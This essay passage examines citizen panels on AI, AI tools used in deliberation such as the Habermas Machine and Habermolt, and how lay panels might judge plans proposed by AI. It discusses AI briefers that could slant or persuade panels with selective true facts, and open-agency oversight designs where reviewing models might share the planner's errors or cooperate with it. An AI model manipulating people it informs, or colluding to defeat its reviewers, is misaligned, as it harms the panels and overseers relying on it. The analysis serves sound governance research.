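Over the weekend, participants became more likely to agree that chatbots copy the biases in their training data, but less likely to think that chatbots would stop students thinking critically. Agreement about bias rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, and by 3 to 4 points in Brazil and Germany.

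### Healthcare in Britain

In September 2025, Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission's research partner, the charity the Health Foundation, had the research firm Ipsos run three workshops with members of the public, held online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff (Ipsos, *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, 2026). The Commission reports 75 participants, while Ipsos reports 78. Experts briefed the participants, who discussed real uses of AI and possible ways to regulate it. Members of the Commission helped design the research and could watch the in-person sessions.

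Accuracy was the participants' first priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the clinician who normally does that work, and apparently meant a clinician who is not rushed. Suppose a radiologist finds 92% of tumours when she has enough time but only 85% in a busy clinic. A tool that finds 88% would improve on the care patients get now but fall short of the participants' standard.

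They also wanted human oversight, especially of diagnosis, and lighter rules for administrative tools. They thought speed was useful for cutting waiting times, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured.

The regulator's summary had a different emphasis. The MHRA (2026) issued a press release with a heading about revealing "public views", and listed among the key themes a balance between tight regulation and moving quickly so that patients benefit sooner. The MHRA was also summarising evidence from companies and health professionals, so this was not selective quotation of the workshops. But readers could not learn from the release that the workshop participants had put speed second.

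The full findings came out in September in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026). The Commission issued its recommendations the same day, according to the government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. Commissioners had seen an advance copy of the findings, but outsiders could not use the full report to press them before they decided.

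### Conditions again

These panels attached conditions to their answers, as earlier panels had on GM crops. Thornton and colleagues found that participants largely supported AI in healthcare if there were strong safeguards. In the 2025 forum on agents, people favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses if agents protected privacy or asked for approval before completing an action, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Tech Policy Press's *Let the public govern AI* reports that people in two earlier forums on chatbots and agents also accepted various uses as long as they were properly informed.

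Some of these conditions are more precise than the "strict control" that GM panels often asked for. A user can check whether an agent asks for permission before it pays. A hospital can compare a tool's errors with a clinician's, although it would have to agree on which clinician to use and how much time to give her.

The British participants also wanted regulators to monitor tools continuously and be able to intervene. Monitoring also matters because a company can update an AI tool after approval, or a hospital can use it on different patients, so the regulator's original tests may no longer apply. A supplier can withdraw software much more easily than anyone can recapture released salmon. But in separate discussions, health professionals warned the Commission that clinicians who rely on AI may lose skills they would need if the tool failed.

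The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience is weaker evidence because its subject was democracy, and AI was one of about a dozen topics that The Brussels Times lists. Its members met for three three-day sessions and delivered 23 recommendations in November 2026. According to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, a Romanian report of the Commission's announcement, the members want citizens to be able to recognise manipulation and benefit from new technologies while the risks are properly managed. This is also a conditional yes, but almost any government could claim to have met the condition.

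### Who controls it and who benefits?

The evidence on this second comparison is more mixed. Participants in the British workshops put accuracy first, whereas safety was not among the five concerns that recurred in the earlier British dialogues. One possible reason is that the organisers asked what regulation should aim for, which invites answers about performance. Another is that the tools would mostly reach patients through doctors, and people in earlier studies trusted the arrangements for medicine more than those for food. Participants did discuss control, mainly whether a clinician or a regulator could overrule the machine.

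Questions about companies were more prominent in a smaller British exercise. In March 2026 the charity coalition National Voices held two-hour online workshops for the same Commission with 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Participants worried about commercial incentives and the use of health data. The young people raised the involvement of private companies, and the carers wanted to know which third parties could see their information. Like the GM focus groups, participants cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about how an algorithm worked. However, "transparency vs commercial interests" was one of four trade-offs that structured the analysis, so the organisers may have introduced the subject.

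The final report of the Belgian panel, which an EU government had convened, still has a heading on the economic system and power relations. Meta's poll left much less room for this subject. Its 12 questions included whether chatbots should say that they are bots, remember past conversations, discuss offensive topics or take part in romantic relationships. None was about who should own or profit from chatbots, or whether a company should release them. Participants could raise such matters with the experts, but the questionnaire could not record their conclusions.

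The panels therefore give some support to the older pattern, but most of that support comes from the exercises with the smallest samples. An organiser could test the pattern by letting panelists write their own questions, as in a consensus conference, and comparing those with the sponsor's.

### Panelists who already use the technology

No NCTF panelist had used a brain chip, but about 60% of the participants in Meta's poll had used a chatbot. When an expert told participants about the mistakes chatbots make, they could check this against their own experience or try a chatbot at home.

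The share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two questionnaires, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the deliberations. Participants' more favourable view of AI might therefore come from the briefing, the discussion or their own use of a chatbot. Researchers could isolate the effect of chatbot use by comparing participants who first tried one between the questionnaires with those who still had not.

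Users and non-users started with broadly similar opinions, though non-users were more cautious about some proposals, such as letting chatbots be offensive. These gaps generally narrowed as both groups changed their views. This suggests experience matters less than organisers might fear, at least for questions about manners and privacy.

But recruitment may have favored people already familiar with AI. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say the results apply to each country's whole population. However, 59.5% of the Americans had used ChatGPT or something similar before they deliberated, while a Pew Research Center survey in July 2023 found that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The two surveys worded the question differently and use was growing, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. YouGov weighted the results for characteristics such as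 age, gender and education, but this does not correct for differences in interest in AI.

Personal experience can also mislead panelists, who may feel well informed about AI in general when they know only one use of it. Someone who has used a chatbot to write emails knows whether the emails were good, but she knows much less about a system that ranks job applicants, because she never sees the people it wrongly rejected.

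### When the subject changes before the report

In October 2023, Meta's participants considered whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations. They discussed this as a choice for the future, but OpenAI began testing a version of ChatGPT that remembered details from one chat to the next in February 2024, two months before Chang and colleagues published their results.

By 2025 the subject had shifted from chatbots that answer questions to agents that act. Opinions about a chatbot's tone are little help in deciding whether an agent should be allowed to spend money. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, from an adviser to the 2025 forum, acknowledges that while people debated how much freedom agents should have, companies were already deploying them and so in effect making decisions.

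Law can change quickly too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October 2025 poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulated algorithms used in decisions about matters such as work, housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) notes that Colorado had repealed and replaced the law by June 2026. Participants had also discussed the legal responsibilities of companies that develop these systems and of those that use them. Their views on these responsibilities are still relevant to the new law, but their opinions on particular clauses of the old one are mostly of historical interest.

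Panels can make their advice last longer by setting standards that still apply when the technology improves. For example, they could require a tool to be at least as good as the clinician, or an agent to get permission before making a payment. A finding that AI is too inaccurate for a given task may be obsolete within months. Organisers could mark and date the parts of a briefing that describe current performance, and ask panelists what they would conclude if the tool became twice as accurate. If their conclusion would not change, it does not depend on the part of the briefing most likely to go out of date.

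These panels mostly judged uses of AI that people could already buy or would soon be able to, and the conditions they set may not work for a general AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work. Asking the user for approval protects her only if she can tell a good action from a bad one. She can judge a train booking, but perhaps not a 200-page investment plan from a system that understands finance better than she does.

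### When the companies on trial hold the poll

Malkin and Alnemr write in *Big tech driven deliberative projects* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, like Meta, have commissioned deliberative projects. The 2025 forum on agents brought together Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. In its announcement, Stanford calls the forum a collaboration but does not disclose who paid for it.

The companies handled the inputs better than the French organisers of 1998 did. The Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, academics in India and other outsiders vetted the 2025 briefing for balance. Some of these reviewers also served as experts in the live sessions. This is a weakness, because someone who has approved a briefing is unlikely to tell participants what it leaves out. Involving six companies makes it harder for any one of them to steer the result towards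 its own product, but all six have an interest in people accepting agents.

The choice of question is more open to criticism. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?". Both presuppose that people will use agents and find them valuable. Meta also chose the four countries for the 2023 poll, all of which had many Meta users.

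Rose, who worked on Meta's programme and is now at IBM, argues for such polls. Companies and governments are building a technology that people distrust, and he wants the public to set the values and priorities while experts work out how to meet them. A company can also change its product much faster than a parliament can pass a law. But Rose expects public involvement to ease anxiety and boost adoption, the motive Wynne criticised in governments. He also concedes that many early initiatives were "nice to have" and easy to keep separate from the decisions that mattered. He suggests a public council that could move from advice to oversight.

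Companies' later actions are therefore the best evidence of their intentions. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to help draft principles for AI, and in 2024 Anthropic added one of the resulting principles, on respect for disability rights, to those it uses to train its Claude models. That is only one principle, but the company can trace the change to the public. After the 2025 forum, by contrast, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of what Cohere was already working on. She may be right, but a company doesn't need to change anything in response to a result that confirms its plans.

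Outsiders can check some of this themselves. Participants in that forum wanted agents to get approval before finalising an action in high-stakes uses, so a journalist could ask each of the six companies' agents to transfer money and see which ones ask for her approval first.

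## AI systems as briefers and facilitators

In Meta's 2023 poll on chatbots, software moderated the discussions, but people answered participants' questions. AI systems can now answer factual questions, write briefings, moderate the discussion, summarise it and draft statements for panelists to agree on. Panelists will notice if an AI moderator keeps interrupting the same person, but they may never notice if an AI-written briefing leaves out an argument.

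### What AI already does

The OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, collected 50 cases from 22 countries for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*. The table gives examples from the chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*.

| Task | Example | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Clara, a chatbot on Madrid's participation website | Explained to residents how to take part |
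| Write or adapt information | Simply Readable, a tool from Swindon council in England | Turned technical documents into an easy-to-read format |
| Moderate | Alice, in an online deliberation for Chile's Senate in 2021 | Shared out speaking time among 514 people |
| Summarise | Insights, in a planning consultation in Cambridge, England, in 2024 | Sorted residents' comments, in about half the usual time by the council's estimate |
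| Draft statements of agreement | The Habermas Machine, in British experiments | Wrote statements for small groups to rank and criticise |

Tools that sort and summarise contributions were among the most common, along with chatbots and automatic translation. But the OECD found its cases through desk research and warns that they do not represent AI use in general. In 32 of the 50 cases, the AI tool was part of a pilot or a one-off project. Many of the cases were consultations open to anyone. Clara explains procedures, which is much easier than briefing a panel on disputed evidence.

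Even a summary can leave out something that matters to a panel. The British government tested an AI tool called Consult on responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool identified themes well and saved analysts time, but had difficulty detecting when a theme was missing. On a panel of 15, the missing theme might be an objection that only one member raised.

### How the Habermas Machine works

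The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that people with different opinions can all accept. Tessler et al. (2024), a team led from the AI company Google DeepMind, presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It uses two language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and works in six steps.

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and gives reasons.
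2. The first model writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. The second model predicts from each member's opinion how she would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The members see the leading candidates, rank these themselves and so choose a winner.
5. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement.
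6. The first model uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the system repeats the prediction and the vote. Members then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to one another.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidates in pairs. Suppose five panelists are considering the insect-resistant maize, and the first model has written only three candidates. The second model predicts these rankings.

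| Panelists | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Sell it with labels | Decide case by case | Wait for a longer trial |
| Two | Wait for a longer trial | Decide case by case | Sell it with labels |
| One | Decide case by case | Sell it with labels | Wait for a longer trial |

"Decide case by case" is the vaguest of the three statements and the first choice of only one panelist, but it beats each of the others by three votes to two. The Schulze method always picks a statement that wins all its pairwise contests, so this one comes first.

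If the second model wrongly predicts that the fifth panelist would rank labels first and case-by-case decisions second, "Sell it with labels" wins instead. The panelists can correct this mistake when they vote, but only if the better statement is among those they see.

### What the 2024 trials found

The trials involved 5,734 people in Britain, who deliberated in separate groups of up to five, although the OECD describes them as a virtual assembly of that size. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of comparisons, a modest lead over the 50% expected if they had no preference. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were people playing that role for the experiment, so an experienced facilitator might have done better. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, since it produced a statement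 in seconds and the mediators needed several minutes.

Groups became less divided after using the machine, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not, so the drafting and criticism seem to have had some effect of their own. Participants may have moved closer together because they understood each other's reasons better, or because they assumed that a statement written for the group must be what the others thought. The researchers checked whether biased statements shifted people's beliefs toward the bias and found no statistical relationship. They did not check whether the beliefs people converged on were true.

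The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them. After the critiques, the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

### What the designers and critics said later

Several of the machine's designers co-wrote *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which openly discusses the machine's limits. The original design deliberately took no account of whether participants' opinions were based on good information. It also assumes that people say what they think, so someone who learns how the system works could exaggerate her position to pull the statement her way. The paper calls for further research on how likely that is.

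AI mediation would be most useful for large groups, since no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions, but people would also find its results hardest to check at that size. A single statement for a thousand people might be too bland to use, or might rest on opinions that nobody expressed. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. However, if three people at every table held the same minority view, it could disappear in the first round even though 300 people shared it. Whether it survived would depend on how well the AI preserved minority views in each round.

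In the chapter *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*, the OECD warns that AI-drafted consensus statements may oversimplify a debate and settle on "central options". The maize example shows how this can happen even when the system counts every vote correctly.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support using AI in deliberation but would keep it at a distance from formal decisions. They also note that people may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to useful disagreement. This is a problem for the 2024 trials, which judged statements largely by how much participants liked them. *Computation and Deliberation*, a *Communications of the ACM* blog post, accepts the trials' statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Participants who never meet have little chance to form such relationships.

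### When an agent takes the panelist's place

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write, read and criticise. Habermolt, a public website, removes most of that work by giving each user an AI agent that deliberates for her. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals she has set and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes an opinion in her name, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one of its own.

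The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the agents' rankings, and recalculates it whenever someone joins or changes an entry. The user may not learn of this until a weekly email shows her something her agent has done. When Low and colleagues wrote, the site had 159 agents, which had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were to see whether agents expressed their users' individual views. On this measure, texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

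| How the opinion came about | Opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agent wrote it from its notes | 766 | 0.745 |
| An agent hosted elsewhere wrote it | 107 | 0.747 |
| The agent interviewed the user on the topic first | 33 | 0.649 |

Agents wrote more varied opinions when they had asked their users about the subject. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without asking began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The agents may have been filling gaps in their notes with whatever a language model would typically write. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions were based on interviews, and users who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. Variety is also an imperfect test, since users who agree with each other should have similar opinions.

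Users can correct anything their agent writes, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote or may never have checked it.

Even an agent that represented a person's opinion perfectly would miss how discussion can change it. Beth, the invented panelist in the potato example, gave up her support for a ban only because of the discussion. An agent that had interviewed her beforehand would have argued for the ban, which she would not have examined. Low and colleagues recognise that deliberation is supposed to change preferences as well as collect them, and leave open whether their site can do this. A user might still reconsider after reading the winning statement, but nothing on the site would show why she changed her mind.

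This loss may be acceptable to a sponsor who only wants to know what people already think. But the case for a lay panel is that its members have studied the subject, and a panel of agents gives no reason to believe that anyone has.

AI can also be used to make people do more of the thinking. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a tool in which users draft a policy, see how many of 90 real interviewees would probably support it, and can listen to recordings of those people explaining their reasons. In an experiment with 44 students, participants reported that the half-hour exercise improved their perspective-taking more when they could hear the reasons than when they saw only the level of support. Their proposals also acknowledged more points of view. The study was small and relied partly on self-reports, but it suggests that organisers can use AI without having it do the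 panelists' thinking for them.

### Misleading a panel with true sentences

A panelist could ask a good AI briefer the same question five times without embarrassment, in her own language, at eleven at night. The briefer could also be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

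Those systems were used to persuade, while a briefer is supposed to inform, so the result shows what an AI system can do when somebody wants it to persuade, not what it does by default. But persuading and briefing use similar methods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

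Fact-checking would catch that loss of accuracy, but accurate statements can persuade too. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The chatbot was moving people towards the truth, but on a question that depends on values, such as whether to grow a crop, nobody could say that one side's supporters needed correcting.

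Suppose there are 20 relevant findings about the maize, all true and equally strong, ten in favour and ten against. A panelist starts out undecided, and each finding changes her odds of approving by a factor of 1.5. After a briefing with five findings on each side, she is still undecided. After a briefing with eight in favour and two against, her odds are

1.5^(8−2) ≈ 11 to 1

which means a 92% chance that she approves. A fact-checker who read the second briefing would find nothing wrong with it.

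Human briefers can also select facts this way, as the earlier experiments on experts and framing suggest. But a witness at a consensus conference speaks to the whole panel at once, so a panelist who knows about a missing finding can mention it. A chatbot that answers panelists separately might tell one about yields and another about insecticide, and neither would hear what the other was told. If every panel in a country used the same chatbot, its omissions would affect them all.

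### What existing experiments measure

The most useful experiment would give some panels an AI-written briefing and similar panels a human-written one, then compare their verdicts. Several studies have tested parts of this design.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (2025), *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* | Persuasive messages by AI and by ordinary people | Both changed readers' opinions by about the same amount |
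| Jakesch and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | Writing with and without an assistant that favoured one side | Writers moved towards the assistant's side, in their texts and in a later survey |
| Argyle and colleagues (2023), *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* | Online arguments about gun control with and without AI suggestions for rephrasing messages | Conversations improved, but opinions on the policy did not shift |
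| Gelauff and colleagues (2023), *Achieving parity with human moderators* | Online discussions with automated and with human moderators | Participants rated them about equally good |

The studies suggest that organisers should worry more about AI that supplies content than about AI that manages a conversation. In the first two studies, AI influenced what people read or wrote, and their opinions changed. The software in the last two influenced how people talked. The Habermas Machine falls between these groups because it writes content but takes its material from the participants.

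None of the four studies tested a balanced briefing. A message that argues for one side is easier to recognise as persuasion, so readers may be more careful with it than with a document that claims to be neutral. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could coach panelists to express their views before a group meets, though they acknowledge the risk of manipulation in such one-to-one conversations. A coach could help someone who is shy or writes poorly, but Jakesch's result suggests it could also change the view she is trying to express.

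### AI briefing a panel about AI

Suppose a panel is considering whether companies should need a licence to develop powerful AI, and a panelist asks a chatbot what licensing would achieve. The company that made the chatbot would have to apply for a licence. That company also chose the chatbot's training data, rewarded some kinds of answers over others, and may have given it instructions that users cannot see.

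A chatbot that briefs a panel on AI may give slanted answers even if the company that made it never tried to influence the panel. A chatbot trained to avoid alarming people may play down a danger that independent experts take seriously, and one trained to warn people about AI may favour strict rules that only large companies can afford. The OECD also warns that incomplete training data can slant the help citizens get. This would be especially hard to notice on a subject where panelists have few other sources. AI also changes quickly, so the chatbot's answers may miss events that happened after its training ended.

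An AI briefer that performs well could also mislead panelists. Someone who gets clear, patient answers from it all weekend may come to think better of AI in general, including systems that have nothing in common with a chatbot.

Using AI to transcribe a panel's discussions is less risky than using it to write briefings. According to the OECD, facilitators of the Belgian citizens' panel on AI recorded the discussions and had AI transcribe them. If a panelist thinks the transcript is wrong, anyone can check it against the recording. A briefing has no comparable original, because people disagree about what a complete account would contain.

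An organiser could look for a slant by asking the chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in the company's name, such as what harm its developer's products have caused and what harm a competitor's products have caused. The answers may differ because one company has caused more harm, so independent experts could judge whether the difference is justified. This test would miss a slant in favour of the whole industry. The organiser could check for that by comparing the chatbot's answers on licensing AI with its answers on licensing medicines or aircraft.

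### Which safeguards have been tested

*Using several models from different developers* would help most if they made different mistakes. Suppose each of three models omits an important objection 20% of the time. If their omissions are independent, all three will omit it less than 1% of the time, but if they were trained on much the same material, the figure could be close to 20%. Habermolt's results give some reason for concern, because the agents hosted elsewhere presumably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were as alike as those of the site's own agents.

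Models sometimes disagree, however. Low and colleagues had one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic judge whether statements represented the people behind the agents. A statement written to be specific beat the standard version 26% of the time according to the OpenAI model, and 87% according to Anthropic's. The researchers had first used only the OpenAI judge, and found that its verdicts varied considerably depending on which developer's model had written each statement. An organiser can use such disagreements to find answers that a person should check, but agreement between models offers little reassurance that an answer is right.

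*Human experts with a right of reply* could correct an AI briefing in front of the whole panel. Experts at consensus conferences already correct facts, so organisers would only need to add the chatbot's answers to the documents the experts check. Experts are most useful if they point out what the answers omit. But they may not have time to read hundreds of private conversations, and experts on AI often work for the companies concerned. None of the studies above tested this.

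Logging an AI briefer's answers lets outsiders check them for slant afterwards, but only if somebody reads the logs. Habermolt users could see everything their agents wrote, and over 90% never revised an opinion. The site uses an AI model to pick out the actions most likely to misrepresent a user and emails them to that user. A panel's organisers could instead pay an independent reader to examine a random sample of the answers and publish the results before the panel votes. They could also give every panelist all the questions and answers, without names, so that nobody receives a private briefing.

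*A control group briefed without AI* is the only one of the four that can show how far the AI moved opinions. Researchers have used similar comparisons to study mediation and moderation, including in the Habermas Machine trials, but those studies did not test briefings. The control group needs a good briefing from people. Otherwise, the experiment would show only that some information has more effect than none.

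Such a test would have to be large. Suppose 50% of people approve of a technology after a human briefing and 60% after an AI one. Researchers would need about 390 people in each half of the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference if everyone read the briefing alone. If people deliberate in groups of ten, and members influence one another slightly (a correlation of 0.1), they would need about 740 in each half. A single panel of 15 is far too small, but a deliberative poll the size of Meta's, which had 1,545 participants, would be large enough.

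## What carries over to judging plans proposed by AI

A chatbot that briefs a panel usually describes a technology or policy that people designed, but an AI system could also write the plan that the panel judges. An AI-proposed future is such a plan and its intended outcome, which people then accept or reject. For example, one AI system might draft a 20-year plan for a region's hospitals, others would forecast its effects and look for flaws, and the residents or their representatives would decide whether to accept it.

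Panels can already question the people who write a ministry's plans. A plan that no human expert fully understands is harder to judge. No lay panel has judged one, so any claim about how a panel would do is an inference from panels on other technologies, tests of AI systems as critics, and philosophers' work on trust in experts.

### The open agency model

The technology researcher Eric Drexler calls one version of this arrangement the open agency model. He contrasts it with the usual picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent has its own goals, makes plans that people may be unable to read, and acts on them. In an open agency, different systems do these jobs.

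1. People give several AI models a goal, with limits on time and money.
2. The models write different plans, most of which nobody will use.
3. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help with the choice.
4. Separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps.
5. Independent monitors check the results, which guide revisions to the plan.

Drexler considers AI plans for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Each plan is a document separate from the system that wrote it, so others can examine it. He says humans may be able to interpret such plans only "with caveats", and suggests rejecting plans that are poorly explained. People set the goals and keep directing the work, but he leaves open who those people should be.

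In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a related design that gives people more definite jobs. Their representatives would first agree which principles and outcomes were open to negotiation. AI systems would then help them state what they want, partly by describing futures that meet every stated wish but people would probably hate. Someone who had asked only for shorter waiting times might see a future in which doctors turn most patients away, and realise what she had forgotten to say. Finally, the stakeholders would read reports comparing the proposed policy with what would happen without it, and vote on whether to go ahead.

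But davidad doubts that people are good at judging plans. He calls their informal ways of evaluating outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", and thinks evaluating plans is harder still. He would therefore have people agree on a precise list of harms to avoid, and have software prove that a policy avoids them. The proof would refer to a scientific model of the world that a group of people fully understood. He hypothesizes that such a model can be built. He has since called the draft describing this proposal largely outdated and replaced it with Safeguarded AI, a programme at the research agency ARIA.

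Other writers also want people to set the aims. *Gaia Network*, a proposal that builds on davidad's, holds that a feasible plan for safe AI must settle its aims through negotiation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI tools for collective decisions before AI starts changing the world very quickly.

Neither Drexler nor davidad describes a lay panel, but one could plausibly help set the aims and review the plan. Consensus conferences already do something similar when panelists write their own questions and then their report. Reviewing the plan is harder than setting the aims, because the expert witnesses may not understand the plan either.

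Some critics of these designs object that any system able to write such a plan would be dangerous in any role. Drexler accepts that very capable models could fill every role, and relies on the separation between roles to limit the damage. That separation doesn't help if the models reviewing the plan share the planner's mistakes or cooperate with it.

### Experts who understand the plan

Lay panels on earlier technologies relied on experts who understood the subject, experts who disagreed, the past conduct of institutions, time to study, and the power to attach conditions and monitor the results. When an AI proposes a plan, experts who understand it would be the first of these to become scarce.

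No one person understands a whole hospital system. A surgeon knows the operations, an engineer knows the ventilators and an accountant knows the budget, and a panel can question each of them. A 4,000-page plan proposed by AI would pose no new problem if each part had an expert who could explain it.

The new problem arises when nobody can explain part of a plan. Suppose the plan moves kidney dialysis to a town with few kidney patients, and the AI system forecasts that this will save lives across the region. If a specialist works out that the move frees nurses for two understaffed wards, the panel can question that specialist. If every specialist thinks the move is wrong but cannot find the error, the panel must either trust the forecast or reject a move that may be right.

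In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between rival experts. The novice usually cannot check their technical claims but can watch them argue, and has some reason to trust an expert who answers every objection over one who answers none. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only polish. Smooth replies would be even weaker evidence from an AI system, because a language model can answer smoothly on subjects where it is wrong. Human specialists would be in nearly the same position as the panel, since they too would be novices about the parts of an AI's plan they could not follow.

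### Critics who disagree

Rival AI critics could partly replace disagreeing experts, provided they make different mistakes. Goldman shows why with a simple argument about probability. Suppose critic X approves a plan, and then critic Y approves it too. Y's approval adds evidence only if

P(Y approves | X approves and the plan is sound) > P(Y approves | X approves and the plan is flawed)

A critic who always copies X fails this test, even if X is very reliable. Suppose that each critic approves 90% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones, and that the panel initially thinks a plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed. One approval raises the odds that the plan is sound to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three independent approvals raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If two of the critics copy the third, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

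The judgments of current AI systems are far from independent of one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula that reduces a jury of 15 to a smaller number of independent people, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of questions, about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71% and their errors were just as closely correlated.

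Adding models from more developers doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their judgments together were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

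These tests used short questions with known answers, so applying their results to 20-year plans is an inference. It may be too pessimistic, because a long plan gives critics many more places to find fault. But two other problems would make such plans harder to judge.

A critic may be less capable than the AI planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges mark a model's wrong answers as correct when they would give the same answers themselves, and underrate models more accurate than they are. Critics with these biases could approve mistakes they share with the planner and object to its best ideas.

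The other problem comes from choosing among many plans. Suppose 100 plans differ in quality, and the critics' errors vary as much as the quality does. The plan with the highest score will usually be better than average, but on average about half of its apparent advantage will come from the critics' errors. Generating more plans therefore also gives the system more chances to find one whose flaws the critics miss.

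Objections are more useful to a panel than agreement. If a critic reports that the plan counts 300 nurses twice, an auditor can check the staff list, whichever system found the mistake. Organisers can also use a mix of AI models as critics. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones, the number of effectively independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, although a majority vote of the mixed group was slightly less accurate than one of the three leading models alone. Human critics could help too, but only with the parts of a plan they understand. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would supply four to six independent votes.

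### A record to judge by

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, because many technical claims become easy to check later. His example is a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only astronomers can assess the forecast now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. People who know no astronomy therefore have reason to trust an astronomer who has made many such forecasts correctly.

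It will be a long time before an AI system that plans 20 years ahead has a track record with such plans, but it could build one on smaller tasks. If it had written 60 one-year plans for individual clinics and none had failed, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. That evidence would cover only small plans and that version of the system, which its developer might replace within months. Testing the system on old decisions is easier but less convincing, because its training data may include how those decisions turned out.

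People can trust a tool without treating it as a person. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. A program that schedules operating theatres might qualify after trials in ten hospitals, but a system that redesigns all the hospitals at once would not, because nobody would know what it could not do.

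*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes basing trust in AI systems on demonstrated competence, claims that others can test, and good habits in handling evidence. It also warns that human review of such systems could become obsolete. A panel could apply the paper's standard for trust by asking the planner for forecasts with set dates, such as ambulance times after one year, before approving anything larger.

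The institutions involved with the system would still have track records. Panelists could ask whether the health ministry had hidden bad results before and whether the developer had corrected known faults. As with GM food, the answers would be better evidence of how people would behave than of whether the plan was medically sound.

### Time to study

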